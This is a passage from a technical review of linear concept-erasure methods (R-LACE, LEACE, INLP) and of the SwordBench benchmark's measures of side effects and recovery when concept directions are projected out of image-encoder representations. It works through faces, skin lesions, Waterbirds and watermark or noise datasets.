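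Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, instead search for one good projection with a method called R-LACE. One optimiser trains a linear classifier to predict the concept from the edited representations, while another adjusts the projection to raise the classifier's loss. The search is difficult because projection matrices don't form a convex set, so the second optimiser works with weighted averages of them and converts the result to a true projection at the end.

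For a yes-or-no concept and one removed direction, the theorem implies that R-LACE's ideal solution is to project out g, the difference in means. The best classifier's loss can't exceed that of the best constant predictor, and only projecting out g raises it to that level. The difference in means can be computed directly, without a search.

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the method that Belrose and colleagues derived from their theorem. An edit must send g to zero, but this leaves open where each image ends up, and LEACE chooses the edit with the smallest average squared change. For a yes-or-no concept, its formula reduces to

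h − g · [a·(h − m)] / (a·g), with a = Σ⁻¹g.

Here Σ is the covariance of all the images together. Using it instead of the within-class covariance changes the length of a but not its direction, so a is again Fisher's classifier direction. LEACE uses a to measure how much of the concept an image contains, then moves the image by that amount along the difference in means. It measures from the average m, whereas plain projection measures from zero.

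In the example, plain projection turns (x, y) into (0, y), and LEACE turns it into (0.8y, y). The 0.8y restores the part of the first number predictable from the second, and it contains no information about the concept. The table compares the edits, assuming normal noise and groups of equal size.

| Edit | Gap left | Best linear AUROC afterwards | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.99 | 0 |
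| Project out the classifier normal | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Project out the first principal component | 0.97 | 0.89 | 2.44 |
| Project out the difference in means | 0 | 0.50 | 2 |
| LEACE | 0 | 0.50 | 1.36 |
| INLP, two rounds | 0 | 0.50 | 3 |

Removing the classifier normal changes the representation least, because a good classifier gives little weight to noisy directions. This may be one reason why, in SwordBench, removing SVM directions harms clean face photographs much less than removing differences in means. This explanation is an inference from the algebra, and the benchmark does not establish it.

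LEACE's smaller change would not help a linear model retrained on the edited representations, since (0, y) and (0.8y, y) contain the same information. It may well help a model trained before the edit, because that model still uses the first number. Belrose and colleagues tested the second case by removing part-of-speech information from every layer of the language model LLaMA-7B. Its prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, and to 3.24 with an older method that removes the same linear information without adjusting for correlations. Removing random directions left the loss at 0.69.

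### Why SwordBench uses plain projection

SwordBench's downstream classifiers are also trained before the edit, so LEACE might have suited it. Zaigrajew and colleagues give several reasons for using none of the three methods. Concept directions are often correlated, so removing a concept repeatedly could damage others. INLP also needs a number of rounds for each concept and task, which would make comparisons less fair. Finally, a single projection often suffices on their synthetic images. These are good reasons to avoid INLP, but they apply less to R-LACE, which can remove a single direction.

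SwordBench leaves out LEACE because researchers usually evaluate concept directions on unmodified activations, and because estimating a covariance matrix takes many images. It uses up to 500 images with the concept and 500 without, which is few for a 768 by 768 matrix. However, this covariance doesn't depend on the concept labels, so one could estimate it from the whole training set. That would be easy for CelebA, a dataset of labelled face photographs with 162,770 training images, and harder for the skin lesion dataset ISIC, which has 1,822.

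A stronger reason not to use LEACE is that the benchmark compares directions, and LEACE always moves images along the difference in means, so there would be nothing to compare.

### Where the guarantee stops

*Nonlinear classifiers* can detect a concept even when the means are equal. Suppose images without the concept sit at 0 on some axis, while half of those with it sit at −1 and half at 1. Both groups average 0, but distance from 0 separates them perfectly. This matters for SwordBench because some of its downstream classifiers have two layers and are therefore nonlinear. Its nonlinear probes detected concepts no better than linear ones on faces and skin lesions, but they were tested before any removal, so the result doesn't show what remains afterwards. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that blocking every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information requires detailed knowledge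 of how the data were generated.

*On new data*, the means are only approximately equal. He, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed this for LEACE in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, using representations rescaled to have variance 1 in every direction. If the concept's signal is strong, the squared distance left between the means on new images is proportional to d/n, where d is the number of dimensions and n is the number of images used to fit the edit. With 768 dimensions, d/n is 0.77 for 1,000 images and below 0.005 for all the training images in CelebA. Plain projection relies on the same estimated difference between the means, so it should have a similar problem. Counterfactual pairs should reduce the error by cancelling the other content of each image. A tester who checks for the concept only on the images used to fit the edit will find that a linear classifier performs at chance by construction.

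*Concepts correlated with the task* cause a conflict that more data can't resolve. He and colleagues studied 19,237 chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the concept to remove was a chest tube, a common treatment for it. Of the images with a tube, 88% showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. Suppose, as a simplification, that a tube adds a vector c to the representation and a collapsed lung adds k. The difference between the average representations of images with and without a tube is then g = c + (0.88 − 0.11)k = c + 0.77k, so removing g also removes some information about the collapsed lung.

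The edit also doesn't fully hide the tube. Let c′ and k′ be what remains of c and k after a linear edit that sends g to zero, so that c′ = −0.77k′. If the disease still shifts the edited representation, k′ is not zero, so c′ is not zero either, and a tube still shifts the representation among patients with the same diagnosis. He et al. proved more generally that when concept and task are correlated, no edit can equalise the means both across all images and within each task class while preserving a linear signal for the task.

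They then applied LEACE to 85 pairs of CelebA attributes, using versions of CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and a fourth encoder. In all four encoders, the removed attribute remained detectable among images with the same task label, and the losses in task performance roughly followed their predictions.

Belrose and colleagues saw a related effect when they removed gender from BERT's representations of short biographies. The existing classifier's accuracy at predicting professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, while the gap between men and women in how often it recognised their profession shrank from 0.198 to 0.084. When they retrained the classifier on the edited representations, accuracy recovered to 78.1%, but the gap grew back to 0.158.

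Some newer methods change what the edit preserves. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) adds a condition that keeps the covariance between the representation and the task label. This protects the linear task signal, but the tube would remain detectable within each diagnosis for the reason above. He et al. instead equalise the means within each task class, which leaves the concept predictable to the extent that the task label predicts it. On the X-rays, their method recovered most of the task performance that linear models lost under LEACE.

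SwordBench's test on faces probably involves the same conflict. Its downstream task is to classify people as male or female. In the training data, nearly everyone with a moustache is labelled male, compared with about 39% of the others. By the same algebra as for the tube, the difference in means for "moustache" should include about 0.6 of the average difference between men and women. Projecting it out would remove information that the classifier needs, even for people without a moustache. An SVM can give less weight to gender because its examples without moustaches include many men. This explanation is also an inference, but it fits the larger side effects that Zaigrajew and colleagues report for differences in means on these photographs.

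## Side effects measured on labelled photographs

SwordBench measures side effects by applying concept removal to photographs that don't contain the concept. For example, removing the moustache direction should not change whether a classifier labels a clean-shaven face male or female, so any loss of accuracy counts as damage. On one set of faces, the average loss ranges from almost nothing to 49.5 percentage points, depending on the backbone and on how the method computes the direction. The photographs also account for some of that range.

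### The procedure

Zaigrajew and colleagues pass the photographs through CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2 and keep the final representation h from each. For each backbone, they train two small downstream classifiers on the training images, a single linear layer and a two-layer network, and keep whichever scores better on validation images. The classifier then stays fixed.

Each of the 16 extraction methods produces a direction v from up to 500 training images with the concept and the same number without it. The team scores the directions on validation images, projects each one out of the test images, and compares the classifier's labels before and after. All the methods share the same images, classifier and edit, so differences in their results come from v.

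On faces, difference in means and similar methods stopped improving at about 300 images per group, but the SVM and logistic regression may still have been improving at the limit of 500. With more data, those two would probably do slightly better than they do here.

### Four datasets and a rejected one

| Dataset | Task | Concepts to remove | Training images | Test images | Link between concept and label in the test images |
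|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Male or female | 39 facial attributes | 162,770 | 19,962 | Much the same as in training |
| ISIC | Benign or malignant | 4 artefacts | 1,822 | 772 | Reversed |
| Waterbirds | Landbird or waterbird | Land, water | 4,795 | 5,794 | Absent |
| Counteranimal | 37 kinds of animal | Groups of backgrounds | 5,485 | 4,679 | Each animal has a new background |

*CelebA* has 40 yes-or-no labels for each face, such as "smiling" or "bald", but no predefined task. The team used "male" as the task and the other 39 labels as concepts.

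*ISIC* consists of photographs of skin lesions, and its concepts are artefacts that got into the picture by accident. Earlier researchers split the images so that classifiers relying on these artefacts would do badly on the test set. A ruler appears next to 81% of malignant lesions and 31% of benign ones in the training images, but next to 8% of malignant lesions and 86% of benign ones in the test images. Only four of the eight labelled artefacts (rulers, hairs, dark corners and gel bubbles) appear in at least 500 training images. The team left out the others, such as ink marks, which appear in 120.

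The *Waterbirds* dataset contains images of birds with artificially replaced backgrounds. In the training images, 95% of landbirds are on land and 95% of waterbirds are on water, while in the test images each kind is split evenly between the two backgrounds. When Zaigrajew and colleagues sampled at random, the resulting "land" direction tracked the type of bird instead of the background. They therefore compared landbirds on land with landbirds on water, and did the same for waterbirds. This solves the problem but leaves few examples, because the training set has only 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. The team considers the dataset low in quality and reports its results only in the appendix.

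*Counteranimal* has photographs of animals in usual and unusual places, such as a polar bear on snow and one on grass. The team trains on the usual places and tests on the unusual ones. Each animal has only one type of background in training, so the data alone can't separate the animal from its background. Of the 329 training pictures in the "snow" group, 274 show Arctic foxes, polar bears or ptarmigans, so a direction for snow will probably include some features those animals share.

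The team also considered *MetaShift*, which groups photographs by the objects that appear together, such as cats with keyboards. They dropped it after finding cat and dog pictures that lacked the animal or the object named in the label. Wrong concept labels are particularly harmful in a test of side effects. If an image labelled "no keyboard" contains a keyboard, any change from removing "keyboard" counts as damage, even when the edit worked as intended.

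### Four scores

*Detection AUC* is the AUROC used earlier for text, computed here from each image's value of v·h. Suppose two images with the concept have values 3 and 1, and two without it have 2 and 0. The image with the concept has the higher value in three of the four mixed pairs, so the AUC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

*Maximum similarity* is the highest cosine similarity between v and the directions the same method found for the other concepts. A low value is supposed to mean that the concept has its own direction.

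However, this score depends on the sign of the similarity, while projection subtracts (v·h)v, which is the same for v and −v. Suppose the moustache direction has similarity 0.3 to "goatee" and −0.9 to "no beard". Its maximum similarity is only 0.3, but projecting out "no beard" would remove 81% of the moustache direction's squared length, since (−0.9)² = 0.81. The team met this problem on Waterbirds, where "land" and "water" point in roughly opposite directions, and used absolute values there. The general definition still uses signed similarity, although CelebA also has several nearly opposite attributes.

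*Cross-concept robustness* measures how much such overlaps affect detection. The team removes each of the other concepts in turn, recomputes the AUC for the original concept, and divides the lowest result by the AUC before removal. If a direction starts with an AUC of 0.88 and the most harmful removal lowers it to 0.72, its robustness is 0.72/0.88 ≈ 0.82.

A robustness of 0.82 means the direction lost 18% of its AUC, but it lost 42% of its margin above chance (an AUC of 0.5), which fell from 0.38 to 0.22. The ratio also favours weak directions. A direction that falls from 0.56 to chance scores 0.5/0.56 ≈ 0.89, which is better than 0.82. Because the score uses the worst removal, it tends to be lower on CelebA, where each concept is tested against 38 others, than on ISIC, where each is tested against three.

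*Collateral damage* is how much steering lowers the classifier's accuracy on images without the concept. If the classifier labels 950 of 1,000 such images correctly before steering and 930 afterwards, the damage is 2 percentage points. Zaigrajew and colleagues consider zero ideal.

### Results on faces

With DINOv2, the SVM directions had an average AUC of 0.88 and damage of 0.02 points (about one face in 5,000). The difference-in-means directions had an average AUC of 0.83 and damage of 15.3 points (about one face in seven). The table gives AUC and damage for all three backbones, averaged over the 39 attributes.

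| Method | DINOv2 | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 0.88; 0.02 | 0.90; 0.20 | 0.91; 0.32 |
| Logistic regression | 0.88; 0.35 | 0.90; 1.23 | 0.91; 1.27 |
| AurA | 0.83; 0.62 | 0.86; 0.58 | 0.87; 0.24 |
| Difference in means | 0.83; 15.3 | 0.85; 17.6 | 0.86; 11.3 |
| First principal component | 0.68; 8.26 | 0.75; 49.5 | 0.75; 32.9 |
| Difference in means, with sparse autoencoder | 0.83; 16.2 | 0.85; 17.7 | 0.86; 10.4 |
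| AurA, with sparse autoencoder | 0.81; 0.01 | 0.83; 0.12 | 0.86; 0.04 |
| S&PTopK (sparse autoencoder) | 0.85; 0.42 | 0.80; 0.00 | 0.84; 0.03 |

AurA uses the images without the concept only to decide which of the 768 numbers in h respond to the concept. Its AUC is within about 0.01 of that of difference in means on every backbone, but it causes far less damage, so the difference in damage can't be explained by how well each method detects the concept.

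Sparse autoencoders didn't reduce damage by themselves, since difference in means did about as badly on their features as on the original representation. The sparse autoencoder methods that did well also discard features that don't help identify the concept. S&PTopK, for example, keeps only a small selection of features. It caused the least damage of any method on CLIP and SigLIP, although its AUC was 0.07 to 0.10 below the SVM's. It did somewhat worse on DINOv2, which the team suggests may be due to a weaker autoencoder. DINOv2's autoencoder reproduces 85% of the variance in the model's face representations, compared with 89% for CLIP's and 91% for SigLIP's.

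These comparisons slightly favour the first principal component, S&PTopK and the sparse autoencoder version of AurA, because the team tried two variants of each and reported the one that performed better overall. For most of the other methods, the team tried only one variant.

The scores for directions were poor guides to damage here. Zaigrajew and colleagues introduced cross-concept robustness as an early warning of damage. On DINOv2, the SVM and difference in means fit that idea, with robustness of 0.97 and 0.82, but the sparse autoencoder version of AurA doesn't. Its robustness is only 0.62, and its maximum similarity rounds to 1.00, so every attribute has at least one near-duplicate among the others. Screening methods by those two scores would have ruled it out, even though it did the least damage on that backbone.

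The first principal component did the most damage on CLIP and SigLIP. A loss of 49.5 points would reduce even a perfect male-or-female classifier to roughly chance accuracy. The method ignores the concept labels, so it finds much the same direction for many of the attributes, with a maximum similarity of 0.97 on CLIP. This may explain the damage. If that direction mostly represents gender, a natural candidate for the largest difference between faces, then the benchmark repeatedly removed gender when it was meant to remove other attributes.

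### Results on skin lesions

On ISIC, the ranking is much less clear. With DINOv2, the SVM had an AUC of 0.91 ± 0.09 and damage of 1.55 ± 2.26 points. Difference in means had an AUC of 0.86 ± 0.07 and damage of 9.02 ± 6.67 points. With CLIP, damage was almost the same for both methods, at 4.14 ± 3.63 points for the SVM and 4.36 ± 8.19 for difference in means.

The intervals are ± two standard errors, calculated from only four artefacts. A 95% confidence interval from four values needs about ± 3.2 standard errors, which would widen 9.02 ± 6.67 to 9.02 ± 10.6, a range that includes zero. Comparing the methods artefact by artefact would also help, because some artefacts may be harder to remove whatever the method.

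Another problem is that the ISIC validation images are also in the training set, so the team scored the directions on the test images instead. That is a sensible fix for detection. But if they chose the downstream classifier on validation images, as they did elsewhere, they chose it on images it had been trained on. That would have favoured a two-layer network that memorised its training data, and such a network might respond to steering differently from one that hadn't.

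A straight boundary seems to be enough for detection on both faces and lesions. Zaigrajew and colleagues compared their linear methods with a curved-boundary SVM and with TabPFN, a pretrained network for small tables of data. With DINOv2, all reached the same average AUC as the linear SVM, 0.88 on faces and 0.91 on lesions.

The team also ran significance tests and concluded that the nonlinear methods did not differ significantly from the SVM or logistic regression. On faces, however, three of their twelve comparisons have p-values below 0.01, and the nonlinear methods did better slightly more often overall. On lesions, the test could not have found a significant difference, because it ranks the differences for each artefact, and with four artefacts its smallest possible p-value is 2/2⁴ = 0.125. The averages are better evidence than the tests, and they suggest that any advantage of nonlinear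 detection is small.

### Damage that comes from the task

The earlier moustache calculation showed why removing a difference in means can also remove gender. Other attributes are closely tied to gender too. In CelebA's training images, 99.96% of people with moustaches are labelled male, and the figures for goatees, sideburns, neckties and baldness are also above 99%. Male is the most frequent accompanying label for 11 of the 39 attributes.

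For these attributes, zero damage isn't obviously the right target. A missing moustache is weak evidence that someone is a woman, a missing beard is stronger evidence, and a classifier may reasonably use both. If steering removes that evidence completely, accuracy on clean-shaven faces should drop a little even if the edit touches nothing else. CelebA's test images also have much the same mix of attributes as its training images, so relying on moustaches doesn't hurt test accuracy, and steering can introduce many more errors than it corrects.

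The task can't account for all of the 15.3 points. Removing the SVM's direction has almost no side effects, even though that direction detects moustaches and other attributes better than difference in means does. Part of the 15.3 points can therefore be avoided by removing the SVM's direction instead, but this usually leaves more of the concept behind, as the algebra in the previous section showed.

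Repeating the test on a smile classification task would help to separate the two causes. About half the faces in CelebA are labelled "Smiling", and a moustache is much weaker evidence about a smile than about gender. If difference in means still caused a 15-point drop, the overlap between moustaches and gender would be a poor explanation.

The clean images for an attribute can also be unbalanced in other attributes. For "no beard", the clean images are the 2,921 test faces with beards, presumably almost all men. An edit that made the classifier predict "male" for every face would cause almost no measured damage on those images.

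### Gains reported as damage

The benchmark reports damage as an absolute value, so a loss of 5 points and a gain of 5 points look the same. This may matter little on CelebA, where gains are unlikely, but successful steering should produce gains on the other datasets.

In the ISIC training images, hairs appear around 72% of benign lesions but only 41% of malignant ones, so a classifier can learn to treat the absence of hair as a sign of cancer. In the test images, the link is reversed, and more than 90% of the lesions without hairs are benign. The shortcut leads to errors on these images, so removing the hair direction should make the classifier more accurate on them. The better the removal works, the larger the "damage" will be. The same is true of gel bubbles.

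Waterbirds has the same problem. The team measures the damage from removing "land" on photographs of birds on water. Of these birds, 78% are landbirds, which a classifier that relies on the background would get wrong. With SigLIP, removing the SVM's "land" direction changed accuracy by 11.6 points, one of the largest values for that backbone. The published number doesn't show whether accuracy fell, which would be serious harm, or rose, which would be the best result in the table.

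The published intervals imply that steering did raise accuracy in some cases on ISIC. If none of the four values is negative, two standard errors can't exceed twice the average, a limit reached when one artefact has all the damage and the other three have none. But SAS, another sparse autoencoder method, has damage of 1.25 ± 8.64 on CLIP, where the limit would be 2.50. Steering must therefore have raised accuracy for at least one artefact and lowered it for at least one other, and the team must have taken the absolute value after averaging.

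The ranking of methods depends on whether gains and losses can cancel. On CLIP, SAS has the lowest damage of all methods because its gains and losses cancel. The root mean square, which prevents cancellation, is roughly 8 points for SAS and about 2.4 points for S&PTopK (damage 1.95 ± 1.56), so S&PTopK would rank first by that measure. On SigLIP, the sparse autoencoder version of AurA has the lowest damage, at 0.43 ± 4.28, but S&PTopK would again rank above it by root mean square.

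Publishing the signed change for each artefact would fix this without new experiments. Outsiders can't easily calculate these changes themselves, because when the preprint appeared in May 2026 the team had only promised to release the code "soon". Most of the directions take just a second or two each to recompute on Waterbirds, but the team estimates that the whole benchmark takes about 5,000 hours on an A100 graphics processor.

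Even a signed average doesn't show how many wrong predictions an edit corrected and how many right ones it broke. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) counts the two separately. In one case, the model confused barbershops with barber chairs. Equalising one concept's activation between the two classes corrected 5 predictions out of 100 and broke 2. SwordBench's formula would give a change of −3 points, and the table would list 3 points of damage, although the edit corrected more predictions than it broke.

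On Counteranimal, the team measured improvement directly by projecting all the background concepts out of the data, training a new classifier on the result, and comparing it with one trained on the original data. On the unusual backgrounds, accuracy with CLIP rose by 2.4 points for AurA, 1.9 for the SVM and 1.4 for difference in means. Removing the LAT directions lowered it by 1.8 points. Here too, the best detector was not the best remover, since the SVM had detected the backgrounds perfectly and AurA hadn't quite. These gains have no error margins, and the differences between the leading methods are small. The experiment is also better evidence about cleaning data before training than about steering a finished model, because the new classifier can adapt to the edit.

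### Low damage from doing nothing

Collateral damage needs to be measured alongside a second score that shows whether the concept is gone, because an edit with no effect causes no damage. On Waterbirds with DINOv2, the first principal component detected the two backgrounds with AUCs of 0.51 and 0.53, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. Edits using this component caused 0.07 and 0.10 points of damage, among the lowest for that backbone.

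For natural photographs, SwordBench reports how well v detects the concept before the edit, but doesn't train a new classifier afterwards to check whether any of the concept remains. A benchmark could measure both removal and side effects. *ESSI* (2026), which removes objects from an image generator's pictures, counts how many of 50 target images no longer show the object and how many of 950 other images still show theirs. A third score measures whether the style is preserved. The average is high only if the edit removes the target and leaves the rest intact, so an edit that did nothing would lose points for failing to remove the object.

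SwordBench also lacks a comparison with random directions. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026) includes one for an image generator. An edit that steers towards cats damaged pictures of trucks, but a random edit of the same strength damaged them just as much, so damage to unrelated content seemed to depend on the edit's strength. On pictures of dogs, only the cat edit removed the dog, which suggests that damage to similar content depends on the edit's direction.

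In SwordBench also, edit size could matter. The SVM's low damage on faces may partly reflect smaller edits, as the previous section suggested. One could test this by moving each representation as far as the edit did, but in a random direction, and measuring the drop in accuracy. Projecting out a random direction wouldn't be a fair control, because in 768 dimensions it would usually remove very little.

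### Accuracy in the worst group

Researchers who study shortcuts usually divide the test images by class and concept instead of relying on a single average. For example, the groups might be landbirds on land, landbirds on water, waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water. *Worst-group accuracy* is the lowest accuracy among the groups. A classifier that relies on the background can have a high average accuracy and still misclassify most waterbirds on land.

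Collateral damage can be zero despite such failures. Suppose the team removes "water" and measures damage on the land photographs, which show 2,255 landbirds and 642 waterbirds. If accuracy rises by 2 points on the landbirds and falls by 7 on the waterbirds, the classifier gains 45 correct answers and loses 45, so the damage is zero. The measure can also suggest harm when the group with lower accuracy has improved. If accuracy drops from 98% to 96% on the landbirds and rises from 60% to 75% on the waterbirds, average accuracy rises by 1.8 points, and the table would show that rise as damage of 1.8.

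In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested five ways of correcting shortcuts, including the projection of a concept direction and Group DRO. Group DRO trains a model to lower its loss on the worst group, and many researchers consider it the state of the art. Delzer and Bender deliberately used little data and strong shortcuts, as one might find in medicine. Methods that build on explanations of the model, including projection, generally did better than the others. The most consistent method adds counterfactual images to the training data, but it requires retraining, so it isn't steering.

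They also found that when a shortcut is strong, the images that contradict it are rare, and the validation set may have too few of them to choose a method or its settings reliably. SwordBench would have the same problem if it reported worst-group accuracy on ISIC, where the test set has only 10 malignant lesions with dark corners and 13 with rulers. A single photograph would change the accuracy for the dark-corner group by 10 points. Waterbirds and CelebA have larger groups for many of their concepts, and reporting worst-group accuracy for those would take almost no extra work.

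### Editing only some images

Much of the damage occurs because projection edits every image, including those without the concept. *Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) proposes conditional suppression, which applies the edit only when a condition computed from the model is met. SwordBench cites this paper but edits every test image.

The simplest condition would be to apply the edit only when v·h exceeds some threshold, so that it changes only images that seem to contain the concept. The benchmark already sets a threshold for each direction on the training images to compute the F1 score. This score combines the share of real cases that a detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct.

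Suppose the moustache detector finds 85% of moustaches and wrongly flags 15% of other faces. Only about 4% of the test faces have a moustache, so it would wrongly flag more than four faces for every one it flags correctly. Still, 85% of the faces without a moustache would be unchanged. If the damage were spread evenly over all faces without a moustache, a loss of 15.3 points would shrink to about 2.3. However, 15% of the moustaches would remain.

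Applying an edit only when a condition is met would make most methods in SwordBench look safer, but part of the improvement would be automatic, since the benchmark counts damage only on images that the condition is designed to skip. It could also remove the benefit of steering. On ISIC, the classifier mislabels many benign lesions because they have no hairs, and an edit applied only when hair is present would leave those mistakes uncorrected and still get a damage score of zero.

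## Recovery measured on paired images

The photographs in the previous section can show whether steering does harm, but not whether it restores the right answer. Suppose a classifier is correct on 90% of skin lesions photographed without a ruler and 74% of those photographed with one, and projecting out the ruler direction raises the second figure to 82%. That gain is half of the 16-point gap, but the two groups contain different lesions, so the ruler may not account for the whole gap. If doctors tend to measure lesions that are hard to diagnose, the ruler itself may have caused only 8 points of it, in which case steering restored all the accuracy lost to the ruler. Measuring the ruler's effect would require a second photograph of each lesion, identical except for the ruler, and no such photographs were taken.

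Zaigrajew and colleagues therefore measure recovery only on counterfactual pairs, which they make by adding a word or some noise to a clean photograph.

### Printed words and image noise

The printed words come from ImageNet-W, which Li, Evtimov and colleagues built to measure a shortcut they had found in ImageNet (*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, 2023). Many of the training photographs labelled "carton" have a Chinese watermark across the middle, naming a carton factory or someone who works there, but none of those in the validation set do. When the team printed a similar watermark on every validation photograph, the accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. Across all the models they tested, accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points.

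SwordBench keeps the transparent overlay but changes most of the rest. It uses ten classes, including cats, huskies, goldfish and churches, and the watermark is the English name of a class. Li and colleagues designed "watermark augmentation", which prints the watermark on random training images so that the watermark no longer predicts any class and models learn to ignore it. For SwordBench, Zaigrajew and colleagues adapted this procedure to teach the classifier to rely on the watermark, by printing on each training photograph the name of its class.

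At test time, the word doesn't match the image. The team chose two mismatches that cause large losses in accuracy, "husky" on cats and "church" on goldfish. The goldfish mismatch lowers accuracy by 24 points with CLIP and 12 with SigLIP. The words don't affect DINOv2, so the results cover only CLIP and SigLIP.

For noise, SwordBench uses ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. ImageNet-C degrades photographs in 15 ways, plus four extra ones, each at five levels of severity. Shot noise imitates the grain that appears because light arrives in discrete amounts, and glass blur imitates the view through a frosted window. SwordBench leaves out the highest severity because it often completely hides the object. The SwordBench preprint's appendix names shot noise and Gaussian noise as the two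 corruptions with consistent accuracy losses, but the results tables cover shot noise and glass blur, and it is unclear why.

Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged training on these corruptions because they wanted to measure how classifiers perform on distortions absent from their training data. SwordBench computes each direction from images with the same corruption it tests. This is reasonable for removing a known concept, but it doesn't test how steering would handle an unexpected one.

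### Steering disparity

The score for recovery is the *steering disparity*:

(clean accuracy − steered accuracy) / (clean accuracy − marked accuracy)

"Marked" images are those with the word or noise before steering, and "steered" images are the same ones afterwards. If accuracy is 90% on clean cat images, 74% on the same images marked "husky" and 88% after steering, the disparity is (90 − 88)/(90 − 74) = 0.125, so steering has recovered seven-eighths of the lost accuracy. A disparity above 1 means that steering lowered accuracy further, and a negative disparity means that accuracy was higher on the steered images than on the clean ones.

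Neither collateral damage nor disparity means much alone, because an edit can score well on one and badly on the other. An edit that changes nothing has a perfect collateral damage score of zero, but its disparity is exactly 1. An edit that makes the classifier answer "cat" for every image gets all the marked cats right, so its disparity is (90 − 100)/(90 − 74) = −0.625, which looks better than full recovery. But with ten equally common classes, this edit lowers accuracy on clean images from 90% to 10%.

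The formula also doesn't make full use of the pairs, because it compares only the accuracies of whole groups. Suppose the classifier recognises 45 of 50 cats in the clean photographs and 45 in the marked ones after steering, but three of the second 45 are different cats. The disparity is 0, although three cats that the classifier recognised in the clean photographs are still mislabelled in the marked ones. Counting the pairs whose two versions get the same label would reveal this without new data.

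### Results for printed words

The table gives disparities for directions computed from 500 pairs drawn at random from all ten classes. The difference in medians uses the median of each number in h instead of the mean, which reduces the influence of unusual images. In the last two rows, the images with and without the word are different photographs.

| Method | SigLIP, "husky" on cats | SigLIP, "church" on goldfish | CLIP, "husky" on cats | CLIP, "church" on goldfish |
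|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAT | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Difference in medians | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Difference in means | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| AurA | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Linear SVM | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| S&PTopK (sparse autoencoder) | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| First principal component | 3.6 | 2.6 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| LAT, unpaired | 3.1 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 3.6 |
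| Difference in means, unpaired | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.15 |

The SVM and S&PTopK did little damage on faces, but here much of the loss remains after either is applied. The SVM recovers poorly even though it detects the words almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.99 in every column. This fits the earlier algebra, in which projecting out the SVM's direction usually leaves part of the concept behind.

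LAT, by contrast, recovers the most on cats with SigLIP, even though its AUC is only 0.81, well below the 0.98 of the difference in means. If LAT kept the part that all the paired differences share, it should find nearly the same direction as the difference in means and detect the word about as well. Its lower AUC suggests that it finds a different direction, perhaps the one along which the word's effect varies most from image to image. It is unclear why removing LAT's direction recovers so much.

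LAT also works only with paired images. When one image shows a cat and the other a tractor, the word accounts for little of the difference between them, and LAT's principal component captures the rest of the difference. The difference in means hardly changes without pairs, because averaging over many images mostly cancels out their contents. Someone who wants to remove a natural concept has no pairs, so the last two rows are the relevant ones.

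Even with paired images, the ranking of the methods depends on where the pairs come from. When the team took pairs only from photographs of goldfish, the SVM's disparity on CLIP fell from 0.43 to 0.08, while LAT's rose from 0.00 to 0.20.

The first principal component does well on CLIP (AUCs of 0.86 and 0.98), where the word seems to be roughly the largest source of variation. On SigLIP, the AUCs are 0.60 and 0.55, and the edit removes something else that the classifier needs. The disparity of 3.6 means that accuracy on the steered cats is 3.6 times the 16-point loss, or about 58 points, below accuracy on the clean ones. Accuracy on clean images also falls by 8.8 points. The other paired methods in the table cause at most 0.08 points of damage on SigLIP.

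### Results for noise

Zaigrajew and colleagues conclude that principal components lead on ImageNet-C, as LAT does on ImageNet-W. Their tables support this only in part.

| Method | CLIP, shot noise | DINOv2, shot noise | SigLIP, shot noise | CLIP, glass blur | DINOv2, glass blur | SigLIP, glass blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First principal component | 0.70 | 2.3 | 0.93 | 1.12 | 1.29 | 0.91 |
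| Difference in means | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1.15 | 1.03 | 0.91 |
| AurA | 0.94 | 1.0 | 0.96 | 1.18 | 1.04 | 0.81 |
| Linear SVM | 0.86 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.16 | 1.03 | 1.0 |
| S&PTopK | 0.91 | 1.0 | 0.97 | 1.15 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| LAT | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.67 | 0.98 | 1.5 |

The first principal component has the lowest disparity in three of the six columns. In one of those, glass blur on CLIP, every method does worse than no steering, including the first principal component at 1.12. It is also the worst method in both DINOv2 columns. The best result on ImageNet-C is 0.70, which means that steering restored 30% of the loss, far less than it did with printed words.

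With SigLIP, every method except LAT separates noisy from clean images perfectly, so detection is not the problem. Most of these methods also have zero collateral damage. An edit that did nothing would score almost exactly the same, with zero collateral damage and a disparity near 1. Most likely, the direction is real but the classifier makes little use of it, so removing it neither hurts the clean images nor helps the noisy ones.

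Projection also can't restore detail that heavy noise destroys before the backbone computes h, whereas a transparent word leaves the cat visible. One could measure how much of the loss is recoverable by training a new classifier on the noisy images' representations. If it does no better than the old one, a disparity near 1 is due to the backbone rather than the steering method. If it does much better, h still contains the information and the methods have failed to make it usable.

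The shot-noise directions are not very specific either. On CLIP, the difference-in-means direction for shot noise has a cosine similarity of 1.0, after rounding, with the direction for at least one other corruption, compared with 0.73 for glass blur. This shot-noise direction probably represents noise in general.

### Controls with known answers

SwordBench's tables have no row for "no steering". That row would show 0 for damage and 1 for disparity, and including it would have made the ImageNet-C results much easier to read.

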